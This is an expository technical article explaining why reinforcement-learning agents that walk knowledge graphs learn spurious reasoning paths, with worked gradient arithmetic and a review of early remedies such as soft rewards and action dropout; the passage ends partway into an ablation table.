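# Spurious paths in reinforcement-learning reasoners over knowledge graphs: why policies learn to guess and how to detect it

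## Answering queries by walking a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as labelled links between things. For example, a link labelled *birthPlace* runs from Marie Curie to Warsaw. Since 2017 researchers have trained software agents to answer questions by following these links. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that is higher when it does well. Much of the method's appeal is that the agent's route to an answer also serves as an explanation of it. But the agent often reaches a correct answer by what researchers call a spurious path, a route that gives no reason to believe the answer.

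### Facts, gaps and paths

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple made up of a source entity, a relation and a target entity, as in (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw). Entities can be people, places, organisations or prizes. The structure is called a graph because the facts form a network when each entity is drawn as a dot and each triple as an arrow. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge graph as a finite set of positive statements. Most graphs can record that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics but cannot record that Stephen Hawking never did.

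A missing triple may therefore be false or merely unknown. Under the closed-world assumption it is false, which is sensible for a company's list of its own employees. Under the open-world assumption it is unknown. Large general-purpose graphs need the open-world assumption because they have enormous gaps. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined 6.5 million people in Wikidata, a graph edited by volunteers, as it stood on 6 August 2026. It found that 63.86% had no recorded birthplace and only 38.26% had a recorded citizenship. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) had already reported that 71% of the people in Freebase, then the largest open graph, had no known place of birth and 75% had no known nationality.

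Some of these gaps exist because the sources are incomplete or inaccessible. Others arise because extraction software misses statements in the text or human editors run out of time.

Some missing facts follow from facts the graph does contain. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) gives a simple example in which one can infer the missing fact (Obama, bornIn, US) from (Obama, bornIn, Hawaii) and (Hawaii, locatedIn, US). Leaving the target of the missing fact open gives the query (Obama, bornIn, ?). The chain Obama → *bornIn* → Hawaii → *locatedIn* → US is a path, and its last entity is the proposed answer.

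Embedding models can also fill gaps in a knowledge graph, without walking it. They represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers and learn a formula that scores how plausible a triple is. They are often more accurate than path-based systems, but they produce no chain of facts to explain an answer.

Researchers test either kind of system by hiding some of a graph's triples and checking whether the system can recover them. They often use two benchmarks, FB15K-237 and NELL-995. FB15K-237 is an extract from Freebase with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 facts. NELL-995 comes from the Never-Ending Language Learning project, which collects facts from web pages automatically, and has 75,492 entities, 200 relations and 154,213 facts.

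### The walk as a decision process

Entities in FB15K-237 have about 20 links on average, so there are roughly 8,000 three-step walks from a typical entity, and far more if the walks pass through a hub such as the United States. Checking them all for every query takes a lot of computation, and most don't help answer it. A reasoner can use reinforcement learning to learn which links are worth following for each kind of query.

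The formal frame is a Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step. At step $t$ the state is

$$s_t = (e_t, e_s, r_q),$$

where $e_t$ is the entity at which the agent now stands, $e_s$ is the source entity of the query and $r_q$ is the query relation. The agent has no access to the answer. Its possible actions are the links that leave $e_t$, each a pair of a relation and the entity at its far end. Researchers add an inverse for every link, written with the exponent $-1$, so that the agent can also walk backwards, say from a university to the people who work there.

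They also add a "stay" link from each entity to itself. Every walk has the same number of steps $T$, usually two or three, and the stay link lets an agent that arrives early remain where it is. At each step, the agent moves to the entity at the end of its chosen link, and the query stays the same.

Only the last entity earns anything. If $G$ is the graph, the terminal reward is

$$R(s_T) = 1 \text{ if } (e_s, r_q, e_T) \in G, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

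This formula implicitly relies on the closed-world assumption. An agent that reaches a true answer missing from the training graph gets a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

The agent chooses each step with a policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that gives a probability to each link $a_t$ available in state $s_t$. In practice, a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence item by item) also gives the policy a summary of the steps so far. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(s_T)]$.

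The usual method is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced as a family of rules that adjust a network's weights along the gradient of expected reward. For the graph walk, the estimate from a single sampled walk is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \sum_{t} R(s_T)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

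with $\eta$ a small step size. In words: let the agent take a walk, choosing links at random according to its current probabilities. If the walk ends at a correct answer, change the parameters so that every link it took becomes more probable the next time a similar state comes up. If it ends anywhere else, the reward is 0 and the walk changes nothing. Then repeat, many thousands of times. The factor $R(s_T)$ is the same for every step in the walk, so a step that had nothing to do with the query gets as much credit as the step that settled it, and this is where spurious paths get their foothold.

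### DeepPath

*DeepPath* (Xiong, Hoang and Wang, 2017) was the first to apply reinforcement learning to finding paths in knowledge graphs. Its task differed slightly from query answering because the agent received both ends of a known fact, such as an athlete and a team, and had to find paths connecting them. The state contained the agent's current position and its distance from the target entity, both as embedding vectors.

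Xiong and colleagues defined the reward as a weighted sum of three terms. An accuracy term gave +1 if the path reached the target and −1 if it did not. An efficiency term, 1 divided by the length of the path, favoured short paths, which they thought offered more reliable evidence. A diversity term lowered the reward for paths similar to those the agent had already found, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. None of the terms measured whether the path was relevant to the relation in question.

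With hundreds of relations to choose from at every step, an agent trained from scratch found no valuable path even after long training. Xiong and colleagues therefore used a randomised search to find paths between the two entities in known facts, and trained the agent to imitate those paths before training it with rewards. They call these "correct paths", meaning only that each path connects the two entities.

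A separate linear model then ranked candidate answers using the presence or absence of each discovered path. On NELL-995, DeepPath reached a mean average precision (a ranking score where 1 is perfect) of 0.796, against 0.675 for the Path-Ranking Algorithm, an older method that collects paths by random walks. On FB15K-237 the scores were 0.572 and 0.541. DeepPath also used an average of 20.3 paths per relation, against 137.2 for the older method. Xiong and colleagues concluded from this that their model extracts "the most reliable reasoning evidence" from the graph.

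The results do not fully support that conclusion. A small set of paths can rank answers well even if some of them are poor reasons for an answer. The example paths in the paper vary in quality. For a person's nationality, the agent went from the birthplace to the country that contains it, which is reasonable. For an athlete's team, one path went from the athlete to the sport and then to a team that plays it, so it reaches every team in that sport. For a person's birthplace, another path went from the person to their university, then to another graduate, and then to the city where that graduate was born. A linear model can give such a path a small weight, so it may do no harm there, but it would be useless as the only explanation of an answer.

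### MINERVA

Soon afterwards, *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) presented MINERVA, a system that does offer a single path as the explanation. It follows the decision process described above almost exactly. The agent is not shown the answer, one policy handles all relations, and the agent learns only from the terminal reward, with no imitation stage beforehand.

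Some additions keep training stable. The system samples 20 walks for each training query. It subtracts a baseline, which is a moving average of past rewards, so that a walk that does worse than usual becomes less probable instead of leaving the policy unchanged. An extra term in the objective rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many links, so that it does not settle on a few too soon. When a query has several known answers, training treats each as a separate query. As Lin and colleagues describe, it also removes the other known answers from the choices at the last step, which forces the agent towards the intended answer.

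MINERVA outperformed DeepPath in DeepPath's own test setting on all ten relations that both papers report, scoring, for example, 0.825 against 0.711 on who works for whom. It used no separate ranking model, so the path that produced the answer was now all of the reasoning. Das and colleagues list as one advantage of their approach that the paths "automatically form an interpretable provenance" for the predictions.

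This claim rests on a handful of examples, with no measurement of how good the paths are in general. One table in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* shows rules that the agent learned on Countries, a small benchmark designed to test logical reasoning. One rule places a country in the same region as its neighbour. This is usually correct, but it can fail for Egypt, which borders Israel, in Asia, as well as Libya and Sudan.

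In another example, the agent had to find Donald Graham's employer. It first followed a link indicating that TNT Post had dismissed him, then returned to Graham, and then followed a hiring link to the Washington Post. Das and colleagues rightly present this as a recovery from a mistake, but a reader who takes the path as an explanation has to know to ignore the first two steps.

### From walks to scores

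Beam search turns a trained policy's probabilities into a ranked list of answers. From the source entity, the system follows every available link, multiplies the step probabilities to get the probability of each partial walk, and keeps only the few most probable walks. It extends those in the same way until the last step. A walk whose three steps have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.27. MINERVA keeps 50 walks at a time. The entities at the ends of the remaining walks become the candidate answers, ranked by probability.

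Several surviving walks often end at the same entity. Lin and colleagues give that entity the score of its most probable walk and drop the repeats. So the explanation a user sees is the path to the answer with the highest probability under the policy. If training has made a better path less probable, the user doesn't see it.

Two metrics measure how good the ranked lists are. Hits@1 is the share of queries whose top answer is right. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so it gives partial credit when the right answer is ranked below first. If the right answers to four queries are at ranks 1, 2, 1 and 10, Hits@1 is 2/4, or 0.5, and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.1)/4, or 0.65. A right answer that no surviving walk reaches counts as having infinite rank and adds nothing to either score.

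By these measures, MINERVA was competitive on NELL-995 with ConvE, a strong embedding model of the time. It scored 0.663 on Hits@1 and 0.725 on MRR, against ConvE's 0.672 and 0.747. On FB15K-237 it fell well short, with a Hits@1 of 0.217 against 0.313. Das and colleagues offer two reasons. More than half of the FB15K-237 validation queries are of a kind that tends to have many correct answers, such as who plays a given instrument, but the evaluation counts only one as correct at a time. Sequences of relations also rarely repeat in that graph, so the agent has few general patterns to learn.

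Both measures depend only on how highly the right answer is ranked, so an agent could reach every answer by a nonsensical path and still get a perfect score.

### How a path becomes a rule

The repeating sequences that Das and colleagues counted are what remains of a path when one removes its entities. Take Obama, Hawaii and the US out of the earlier example and only the order of relations is left, *bornIn* and then *locatedIn*. This is a relation path. Put variables where the entities stood and it becomes a general rule:

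$$\text{bornIn}(x, z) \wedge \text{locatedIn}(z, y) \Rightarrow \text{bornIn}(x, y).$$

The part before the arrow is the rule's body, and the fact it predicts is the head. Unlike the path, which concerned one man, the rule covers anyone with a recorded birthplace, so one can check it against the rest of the graph.

The basic check is rule confidence, which is the share of cases where the predicted fact is true, out of all cases where the relation path can be followed. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that people speak the official language of the country where they were born. The rule holds for Emmanuel Macron and French but fails for people who grew up elsewhere. Suppose this path connects 40 pairs of a person and a language in some graph, and the person speaks the language in 30 of them. The rule then has confidence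 30/40, or 0.75.

In practice, a program can count only what the graph records, so missing facts can distort the result. The standard count treats every unrecorded prediction as false. Suppose that 6 of the 10 failures concern people for whom the graph lists no language. A common alternative excludes those 6, which raises confidence to 30/34, or about 0.88. This assumes that if the graph lists one language for a person, it lists them all. As Ławrynowicz and colleagues point out, the assumption works well for birthplaces but badly for languages, where it can lead to the conclusion that Macron speaks no English.

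Programs that mine rules from a graph tend to accept rules with low confidence. *Rule2Text* (2025), which translates mined rules into plain language, started from rules with a standard confidence of at least 0.1, so a rule could qualify even if 90% of its predictions were missing from the graph.

High confidence doesn't guarantee a good explanation. For example, in a graph where nearly everybody is American, almost any relation path that ends at the United States will give the correct nationality most of the time.

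### Tom and MIT

*Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small invented graph that includes a man called Tom. For the query (Tom, educatedAt, ?), MIT is a correct answer, and three different paths lead to it.

| Path | Route from Tom to MIT | Where else the same relations lead from Tom |
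|---|---|---|
| Teacher path | Mary taught Tom; Mary works at MIT | A high school, where Tom's other teacher, Dave, works |
| Friend path | Tom is friends with John; John studied at MIT | Stanford, where his friend Alice studied |
| Stranger path | Tom was born in the U.S.; so was Jerry; Jerry once visited MIT | Carnegie Mellon, which Jerry also visited, and Berkeley, which another American, Bob, visited |

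The stranger path is spurious, meaning that it reaches a correct answer without giving a reason to believe it. Every link is a true fact and the answer is also true, so fact-checking will not expose the fault, which lies in the step from the facts to the conclusion. Hundreds of millions of people were born in the same country as Tom, and the places they have visited are not evidence of where he studied.

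Lin and colleagues give a similar example, also from a made-up graph. The path goes from Obama through an endorsement to John McCain, then to the United States, where McCain lives, and then to Hawaii, one of its states. Obama was born in Hawaii, but the endorsement has no bearing on where he was born.

The other two paths are harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues regard the teacher path as solid, because Tom must have studied where his teacher teaches. That inference is too strong, since Mary may have taught Tom at a school and moved to MIT later, and the graph has no dates to rule that out. The path does hold up in their toy graph, because Tom attended the high school where Dave works too. They call the friend path logically spurious but much better than the stranger path, since people often make their friends at university. Because spuriousness comes in degrees, they went on to give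 each path a numerical score.

The terminal reward has no such gradations. All three walks end at MIT, so each of them earns exactly 1.

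## Why reward for the final answer strengthens the wrong path

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, met the same problem in a different task. They trained a neural network to translate English instructions into short programs that change a simple scene. In their opening example, the instruction is for a man in a yellow hat to move to the left of a woman in blue. The training data included the scene before and after the move, but not the program. The correct program identifies the man by his hat and the destination by the woman's shirt. Another program, which Guu and colleagues call a spurious program, moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1. Because the man also has a red shirt and position 1 happens to be on the woman's left, this program produces the same final scene and earns the same reward of 1.

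For each training example they found, on average, at least 1,600 programs that gave the right output, almost all of them wrong interpretations of the instruction. There are so many because a program can identify a person by shirt, hat or position, and a destination in just as many ways, and the combinations multiply over several moves. A year later, Lin and colleagues applied this explanation to spurious paths in knowledge graphs, with paths in place of programs and answers in place of outputs.

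### Two advantages of an early lead

Guu and colleagues identify two causes, and either would be enough to cause trouble.

The first is exploration. Training can strengthen only the programs it tries, and it mostly tries those that the current policy makes probable. If the correct program starts with a low probability, the search will usually miss it, so its probability will stay low. Meanwhile, the spurious programs that the search does find become more probable and turn up more often.

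Even a policy that starts out choosing each word of a program uniformly at random is far more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, because the short program involves fewer choices. In an example from Guu and colleagues, a short spurious program starts with about 100 times the probability of the longer correct one.

The second cause would remain even if the search found every program and the gradient were exact. Policy-gradient training reinforces each rewarded program in proportion to its current probability. In the case just described, the spurious program gets about 99% of the reinforcement and the correct one gets 1%, although both earned the same reward.

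*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) later identified the same two causes in language models. Among correct outputs, training reinforces the more likely ones more often, which the paper calls selection bias, and also raises their probability by more, which it calls reinforcement bias.

### The arithmetic of two paths

The second cause is easiest to see in a small calculation. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that the policy chooses a whole path in one draw instead of step by step. Each path $i$ has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

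$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

For one query, a spurious path has probability $p_s = 0.10$ and a reasonable path has probability $p_c = 0.01$. Both reach the answer and earn a reward of 1, while all other paths earn 0. The expected reward $J$ is then the total probability of the two rewarded paths, 0.11.

REINFORCE moves each logit in the direction that increases $J$. Raising $\theta_i$ makes path $i$ more probable and all others less so, which gives

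$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i R_i - p_i \sum_j p_j R_j = p_i (R_i - J).$$

This push is 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 for the spurious path and 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089 for the reasonable one. Both paths earned 0.89 more than the average reward, but the spurious path gets ten times the push because it was ten times as probable.

To see where this leads, let the steps become very small, so that training is a continuous flow with $d\theta_i/dt = p_i(R_i - J)$. The denominators of the two softmax probabilities cancel, so the log of their ratio is just $\theta_s - \theta_c$, and it changes at the rate

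$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_s}{p_c} = (p_s - p_c)(1 - J).$$

Both factors are positive as long as the spurious path is ahead and some probability remains on wrong answers, so the lead can only grow. The ratio between the two paths' probabilities grows as well as the difference. If thousands of other paths share the remaining 0.89 evenly, then when the spurious path has risen to 0.5, the reasonable path has fallen to about 0.006, and the ratio has gone from 10 to about 82. When the spurious path reaches 0.9, the ratio is about 730. The reasonable path's logit rises throughout, but its probability falls because the spurious path's logit rises much faster.

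The reward does not penalize this outcome. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always gives the same correct output earns the same reward as one that spreads its probability over all correct outputs, and that REINFORCE has no mechanism for preferring either. The final policy depends on where training started and on chance in sampling.

In practice, training uses sampled paths, which puts the less likely path at a further disadvantage. MINERVA draws 20 walks per query. At the starting probabilities above, a batch has an 88% chance of including the spurious path and an 18% chance of including the reasonable one. Once the spurious path's probability reaches 0.9, the chance of including the reasonable path falls to about 2%, so that path rarely receives its small update.

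Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a similar result for GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in language-model training that scores each sampled output against the average of its group. The log ratio of two correct outputs' probabilities is again expected to grow in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. They tested this on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. The policy ended with nearly all its probability on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all three started out equally likely, chance differences between samples determined which one the policy came to favor.

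Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that both REINFORCE and GRPO collapse in this way when several options are equally good. They also examine a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With the penalty, REINFORCE no longer collapses onto one option, but the good options keep their initial proportions, so the spurious path in the example would keep its tenfold lead. That may be acceptable for a language model whose initial preferences come from a great deal of human text, but a graph walker trained from scratch has no such preferences worth keeping.

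The calculation simplifies a lot. An actual policy chooses step by step and uses the same parameters for all queries, so an update for one query also changes the probabilities for others. This can help or hurt, as the last part of this section explains. Jiang and colleagues later found that path quality on real graphs fell as training went on.

### Changing the weights

Guu and colleagues compared REINFORCE with maximum marginal likelihood, the usual method for learning programs from their outputs. REINFORCE maximizes $J$, the total probability of the rewarded programs, while maximum marginal likelihood maximizes $\log J$. The gradient of $\log J$ is the gradient of $J$ divided by $J$. In the example, this multiplies both pushes by 1/0.11, or about nine, to 0.809 and 0.081, and leaves their ratio at ten to one.

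Dividing by $J$ does change how queries are weighted against each other. A query that the policy almost always gets wrong has a tiny $J$, so it contributes almost nothing under REINFORCE but gets a much larger weight under maximum marginal likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) gives a single formula for several methods, in which the gradient of $J$ is multiplied by 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning, $1/\sqrt{J(1-J)}$ for GRPO and $1/J$ for maximum likelihood. In a test on image classification, REINFORCE made hardly any progress from low initial success rates, while maximum likelihood improved steadily. But each of these weights depends only on how often the policy succeeds at the query as a whole, so none of them can change the balance between two rewarded paths for the same query.

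Guu and colleagues therefore proposed what they call a meritocratic update. It takes each rewarded program's share of the rewarded probability, raises it to a power $\beta$, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_\beta(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j\,:\,R_j = 1} p_j^{\,\beta}}.$$

The push on a rewarded path's logit is then $q_\beta(i) - p_i$. Setting $\beta = 1$ recovers maximum marginal likelihood, while $\beta = 0$ weights all rewarded paths equally, treating each as a correct example to imitate.

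| Update | Push on the spurious path | Push on the reasonable path | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.089 | 0.0089 | Widens |
| Maximum marginal likelihood ($\beta = 1$) | 0.809 | 0.081 | Widens, about nine times as fast |
| Meritocratic, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | Widens at first, closes later |
| Meritocratic, $\beta = 0$ | 0.40 | 0.49 | Closes |

With equal weights, the reasonable path gets the larger push, but the two paths settle at 0.5 each because the update doesn't distinguish between them. Equal weighting removes the spurious paths' head start but doesn't reduce their number. If a query has 1,600 rewarded paths and only a handful are reasonable, nearly all of the total weight still goes to spurious ones.

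### Results with programs

Guu and colleagues took the scenes for their experiments from SCONE, a dataset with three domains. Alchemy has beakers of coloured chemicals, Tangrams has a row of shapes, and Scene has a stage with people in coloured shirts and hats. Their method, RANDOMER, combined the meritocratic update with a randomised beam search, which sometimes keeps a random partial program instead of the most probable one.

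With a beam of 32 programs and ordinary maximum-likelihood weights, randomising the search raised the percentage of five-instruction tests that ended in the right scene from 23.2 to 48.3 in Alchemy, from 0.0 to 34.3 in Tangrams and from 20.1 to 33.5 in Scene. A conventional beam four times as large still scored lower in all three. This supports the first of the two causes, since the randomised search differs only in which programs it finds.

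The results for the weights are less tidy. The table gives accuracy on the same five-instruction tests, with the randomised search in every row.

| Weight on rewarded programs | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present probability (as in REINFORCE) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood ($\beta = 1$) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Equal weights ($\beta = 0$) | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

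No single value of $\beta$ was best in every domain. Equal weights gave a large gain in Scene, where a program can refer to a person in many ways, and a large loss in Tangrams, where it can refer to a shape only by its position. In Alchemy the three values of $\beta$ gave similar final results, but equal weights reached 60% accuracy on the validation set in half the time. Guu and colleagues suggest that a low $\beta$ helps early in training, when the policy's probabilities are unreliable, and lowers accuracy later, when they are more reliable.

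REINFORCE can do much better than the near-zero scores in the first row. In a separate comparison, with its usual random sampling and some forced exploration, it scored 44.6, 37.3 and 33.9. The 37.3, in Tangrams, was slightly above RANDOMER's 37.1.

In one training example, the instruction was to move a man in a purple shirt and red hat to the right of another man. Maximum marginal likelihood with conventional beam search gave a probability of 0.887 to a spurious program that moved the second person in the list to position 2 on the stage and ignored clothing. RANDOMER's most probable program was correct but had a probability of only 0.122, with the rest spread over several other programs. Maximum marginal likelihood fitted this example better by its own objective, but at test time it referred to people only by position, while RANDOMER had also learned to use shirts and hats.

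Later experiments cast doubt on equal weighting as a general solution. Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, tested the same family of updates on a dataset of linked questions about tables. Equal weighting scored 31.3%, about the same as maximum marginal likelihood at 31.0%, while putting all the weight on the most probable rewarded program scored 41.6%.

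Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, found the same on six question-answering tasks. Their method lists the possible solutions in advance and, at each update, trains only on the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. On WikiSQL, which requires writing database queries, the method scored 83.9%, compared with 70.5% for maximum marginal likelihood.

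In the two-path example, this method would do worst, pushing the spurious path by 0.90 and the reasonable one by −0.01. Yet the solutions it learned were mostly sound. Among WikiSQL predictions that gave the right answer, 88.5% matched the human-written query exactly, and some of the others were correct in a different form. Min and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of candidate solutions to one arithmetic question during training. All started small and similar, and the true calculation gradually became more probable than those that gave the right number by accident.

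Training on the solution the model scores highest works if that solution is usually correct, and the conditions in these experiments were favourable. Half of the WikiSQL training questions had five or fewer candidate solutions. Several of the models started from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and for reading comprehension Min and colleagues mixed in marginal-likelihood updates to keep the method from settling on a poor solution. Misra and colleagues found that the winner-take-all update gained the most from a better search. When they steered the search towards programs that share words with the question, its score rose to 45.2%, while the score for equal weighting fell slightly to 30.1%. For their best method, the same steering cut the number of spurious top-ranked programs from 53 to 23 in a sample of 100 training examples. They note that random noise in the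 search need not favour correct programs.

A graph walker trained from scratch with only a terminal reward is closer to Guu and colleagues' situation. It has a huge number of routes to choose from, and nothing makes the first successful one likely to be good.

### Why the spurious path is usually first

Spurious paths normally have this head start because a walk can easily reach the right answer by chance. A typical entity in FB15K-237 has roughly 8,000 three-step walks starting from it, and the graph has 14,505 entities. If those walks ended evenly across the graph, one would reach any given answer about half the time.

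As a rough rule, the chance that a walk ends at an entity grows with the number of links leading into it. About 28 of the 8,000 walks would end at an answer with 50 times the average number of incoming links, such as a large country. These figures leave out inverse links, which roughly double the number of choices at every step and so multiply the number of walks by about eight.

Only a few of the routes that reach the answer are likely to be good reasons for it. Suppose 2 are, and the other 28 reach it by accident. An untrained policy that draws 20 random walks has about a 7% chance of following at least one of these 30 routes, so most early batches contain no reward. When the first reward arrives, the odds are 14 to 1 that it came from a spurious path, and the update then makes that path more probable in the next batch.

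Lin and colleagues argue that spurious paths in a knowledge graph usually outnumber correct ones, so the agent tends to find spurious paths first, which increasingly biases its later exploration towards them. Entities with many incoming and outgoing links often make the problem worse, they add. Their remedy, action dropout, blocks random links during training to force the agent to try other paths.

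The number of links at each entity also affects how likely an individual path is. If an untrained policy chooses evenly among the available links, a walk through three entities with 5 links each has a probability of 1/125, while a walk through three entities with 50 links each has a probability of 1/125,000. The first walk is a thousand times more likely before training begins, for reasons unrelated to the query. Short programs had a similar advantage over long ones.

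### When coincidences cancel

MINERVA's accuracy shows that policies trained on terminal rewards do learn something useful, so some effect must counteract this problem. Guu and colleagues describe it in a footnote. The two causes they identify concern the gradient for a single example, but training adds up the gradients of many examples. If several instructions mention a yellow hat, a program that interprets the phrase as a yellow hat will work for all of them, but the spurious programs that happen to work for each instruction will follow no consistent pattern. The correct program's gradients therefore accumulate, while those of the spurious programs point in different directions and may cancel out.

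The same should hold for relation paths. The stranger path led from Tom to MIT by coincidence, and for a different student the same relations would usually lead to a wrong answer.

Suppose, in a variation on the earlier example, that the policy chooses a relation path for all queries of one type, again with probability 0.10 for the spurious path and 0.01 for the reasonable one. The spurious path reaches the right answer in 2% of queries and the reasonable path in 60%. The push on each logit is $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $r_i$ is the path's success rate and $J$ is now 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.008. This gives 0.0012 for the spurious path and 0.0059 for the reasonable one. The reasonable path gets about five times the push, even though it starts with a tenth of the probability.

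With the same head start, the spurious path would need to succeed in only about 7% of queries to be strengthened more than the correct path at first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) contains a similar case with three options and exact gradients. When the best option began with a probability of 0.05 and a rival with 0.01, the best option's probability rose from the start. When those two probabilities were swapped, it fell at first. Exact gradients eventually favour the best option, but a policy that learns from samples may have stopped trying it by then.

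Cancellation also requires examples to share parameters. A large network can avoid the conflict by learning a separate quirk for each example, and an experiment by Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, suggests how much this can reduce accuracy on new examples. Their agent had to follow written directions through a small maze with traps. They stored the intended route for every training maze in the agent's memory, so poor exploration could not explain its errors. An agent trained only on these routes solved 92.6% of new mazes. When they added some routes that reached the goal without following the directions, accuracy stayed at about 100% on the training mazes but fell to 69.8% on new ones.

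A graph walker can memorise in the same way because its state includes the query's source entity. It can learn that a particular path works for Tom without learning anything about where people study.

Finally, cancellation removes only the paths that fail on other queries. If the spurious path's success rate rises from 2% to 50%, still below the reasonable path's 60%, its push becomes 0.044, about eight times the reasonable path's 0.0054. A path can succeed that often without being a good reason, for instance by leading to the most common answer. The pushes from such a statistical shortcut add up across queries, as those from a sound rule do.

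## Early remedies: blocked edges, softer rewards and mined rules

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers treated spurious paths mainly as a failure of exploration or a lack of guidance. They changed which walks an agent tries during training, or gave it hints from outside the reward about which walks to prefer. Lin and colleagues proposed the first remedies specifically for graph walkers. They first distinguished two faults in the terminal reward. An agent receives no reward for reaching a true answer that is missing from the training graph, which they call a false negative, and it receives the full reward for reaching a recorded answer by a spurious path.

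### A softer reward for missing facts

False negatives can make a policy less likely to follow good paths. MINERVA subtracts an average of past rewards from each new one, so a walk that receives a reward of 0 becomes less probable. Suppose a relation path leads to a true answer in 9 of 10 queries, but the training graph records only 6 of those 9 answers. During training the path appears to succeed 60% of the time, and the update penalises it for three correct answers as well as its one error.

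Lin and colleagues' remedy uses an embedding model, either ConvE or an alternative called ComplEx. They first train this model on the graph, so that it can score how plausible any triple is, and then leave it unchanged while the agent learns. If $R_b$ is the original reward of 1 or 0 and $f$ is the embedding model's score, the new reward is

$$R(s_T) = R_b(s_T) + \bigl(1 - R_b(s_T)\bigr)\, f(e_s, r_q, e_T).$$

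The agent still receives a reward of 1 for a recorded answer. For any other answer, the reward is the answer's plausibility score. For example, if a walk from Tom ends at Stanford and the model gives (Tom, educatedAt, Stanford) a score of 0.3, the agent receives 0.3 instead of 0.

This soft reward does not fix the second fault. The score depends only on the walk's start and end entities and the query relation, so any two paths that end at the same entity get the same reward. In the earlier example of two rewarded paths, soft rewards for other answers would raise the average reward and shrink both pushes by the same factor, leaving their ratio at ten to one. The soft reward could even help some spurious paths. If the embedding model gives a high score to the United States as a nationality for nearly everyone, any path that ends there gets some reward, even when the graph lists no nationality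 for the person.

### Blocking links at random

Action dropout, Lin and colleagues' remedy for spurious paths, acts at each step of a training walk. The agent chooses among the links left unblocked, and its altered policy is

$$\tilde{\pi}_\theta(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, m_a + \epsilon, \qquad m_a \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1 - \alpha).$$

Here $m_a$ is 0 with probability $\alpha$, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. If every link is blocked, the small constant $\epsilon$ makes the agent choose uniformly at random.

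The blocking affects only how walks are sampled. Lin and colleagues still compute the update with the original probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and they block no links at test time.

The two-path example shows roughly how much this can help. When the spurious path had reached a probability of 0.9, the reasonable one had fallen to about 0.001, and a batch of 20 walks had only a 2% chance of including it. Suppose that each draw blocks half of all paths at random. The spurious path is then unavailable half the time, and the remaining paths split its probability. This raises the chance that a batch includes the reasonable path to about 12%.

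The update formula that Lin and colleagues give does not correct for the altered sampling, so a path's reinforcement depends on how often the agent draws it with some links blocked. Without dropout, the spurious path's expected push at this point is about 730 times that of the reasonable path. With dropout it is about 7 times. The gap still widens, but much more slowly. (This simplifies the method, which blocks links and not whole paths.)

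Lin and colleagues compare dropout's effect to Guu and colleagues' randomised search and say that dropout is simpler to implement on a graph. It has the same limitation, because the mask blocks good links as often as bad ones, and the walks it makes more likely include all the other spurious routes.

### The ablation

Lin and colleagues measured what each remedy contributed by removing one at a time and comparing MRR on development sets, which are queries held back for tuning. Besides FB15K-237 and NELL-995, they used three other graphs. UMLS contains 135 medical concepts, Kinship describes relations among 104 members of an Aboriginal Australian community, and WN18RR links 40,945 word meanings from the WordNet dictionary. The MRR values in the table and the accuracy scores below are on a scale where 100 is perfect.

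| Graph | Average links per entity | Dropout rate $\alpha$ | Full system | Without soft reward | Without action dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
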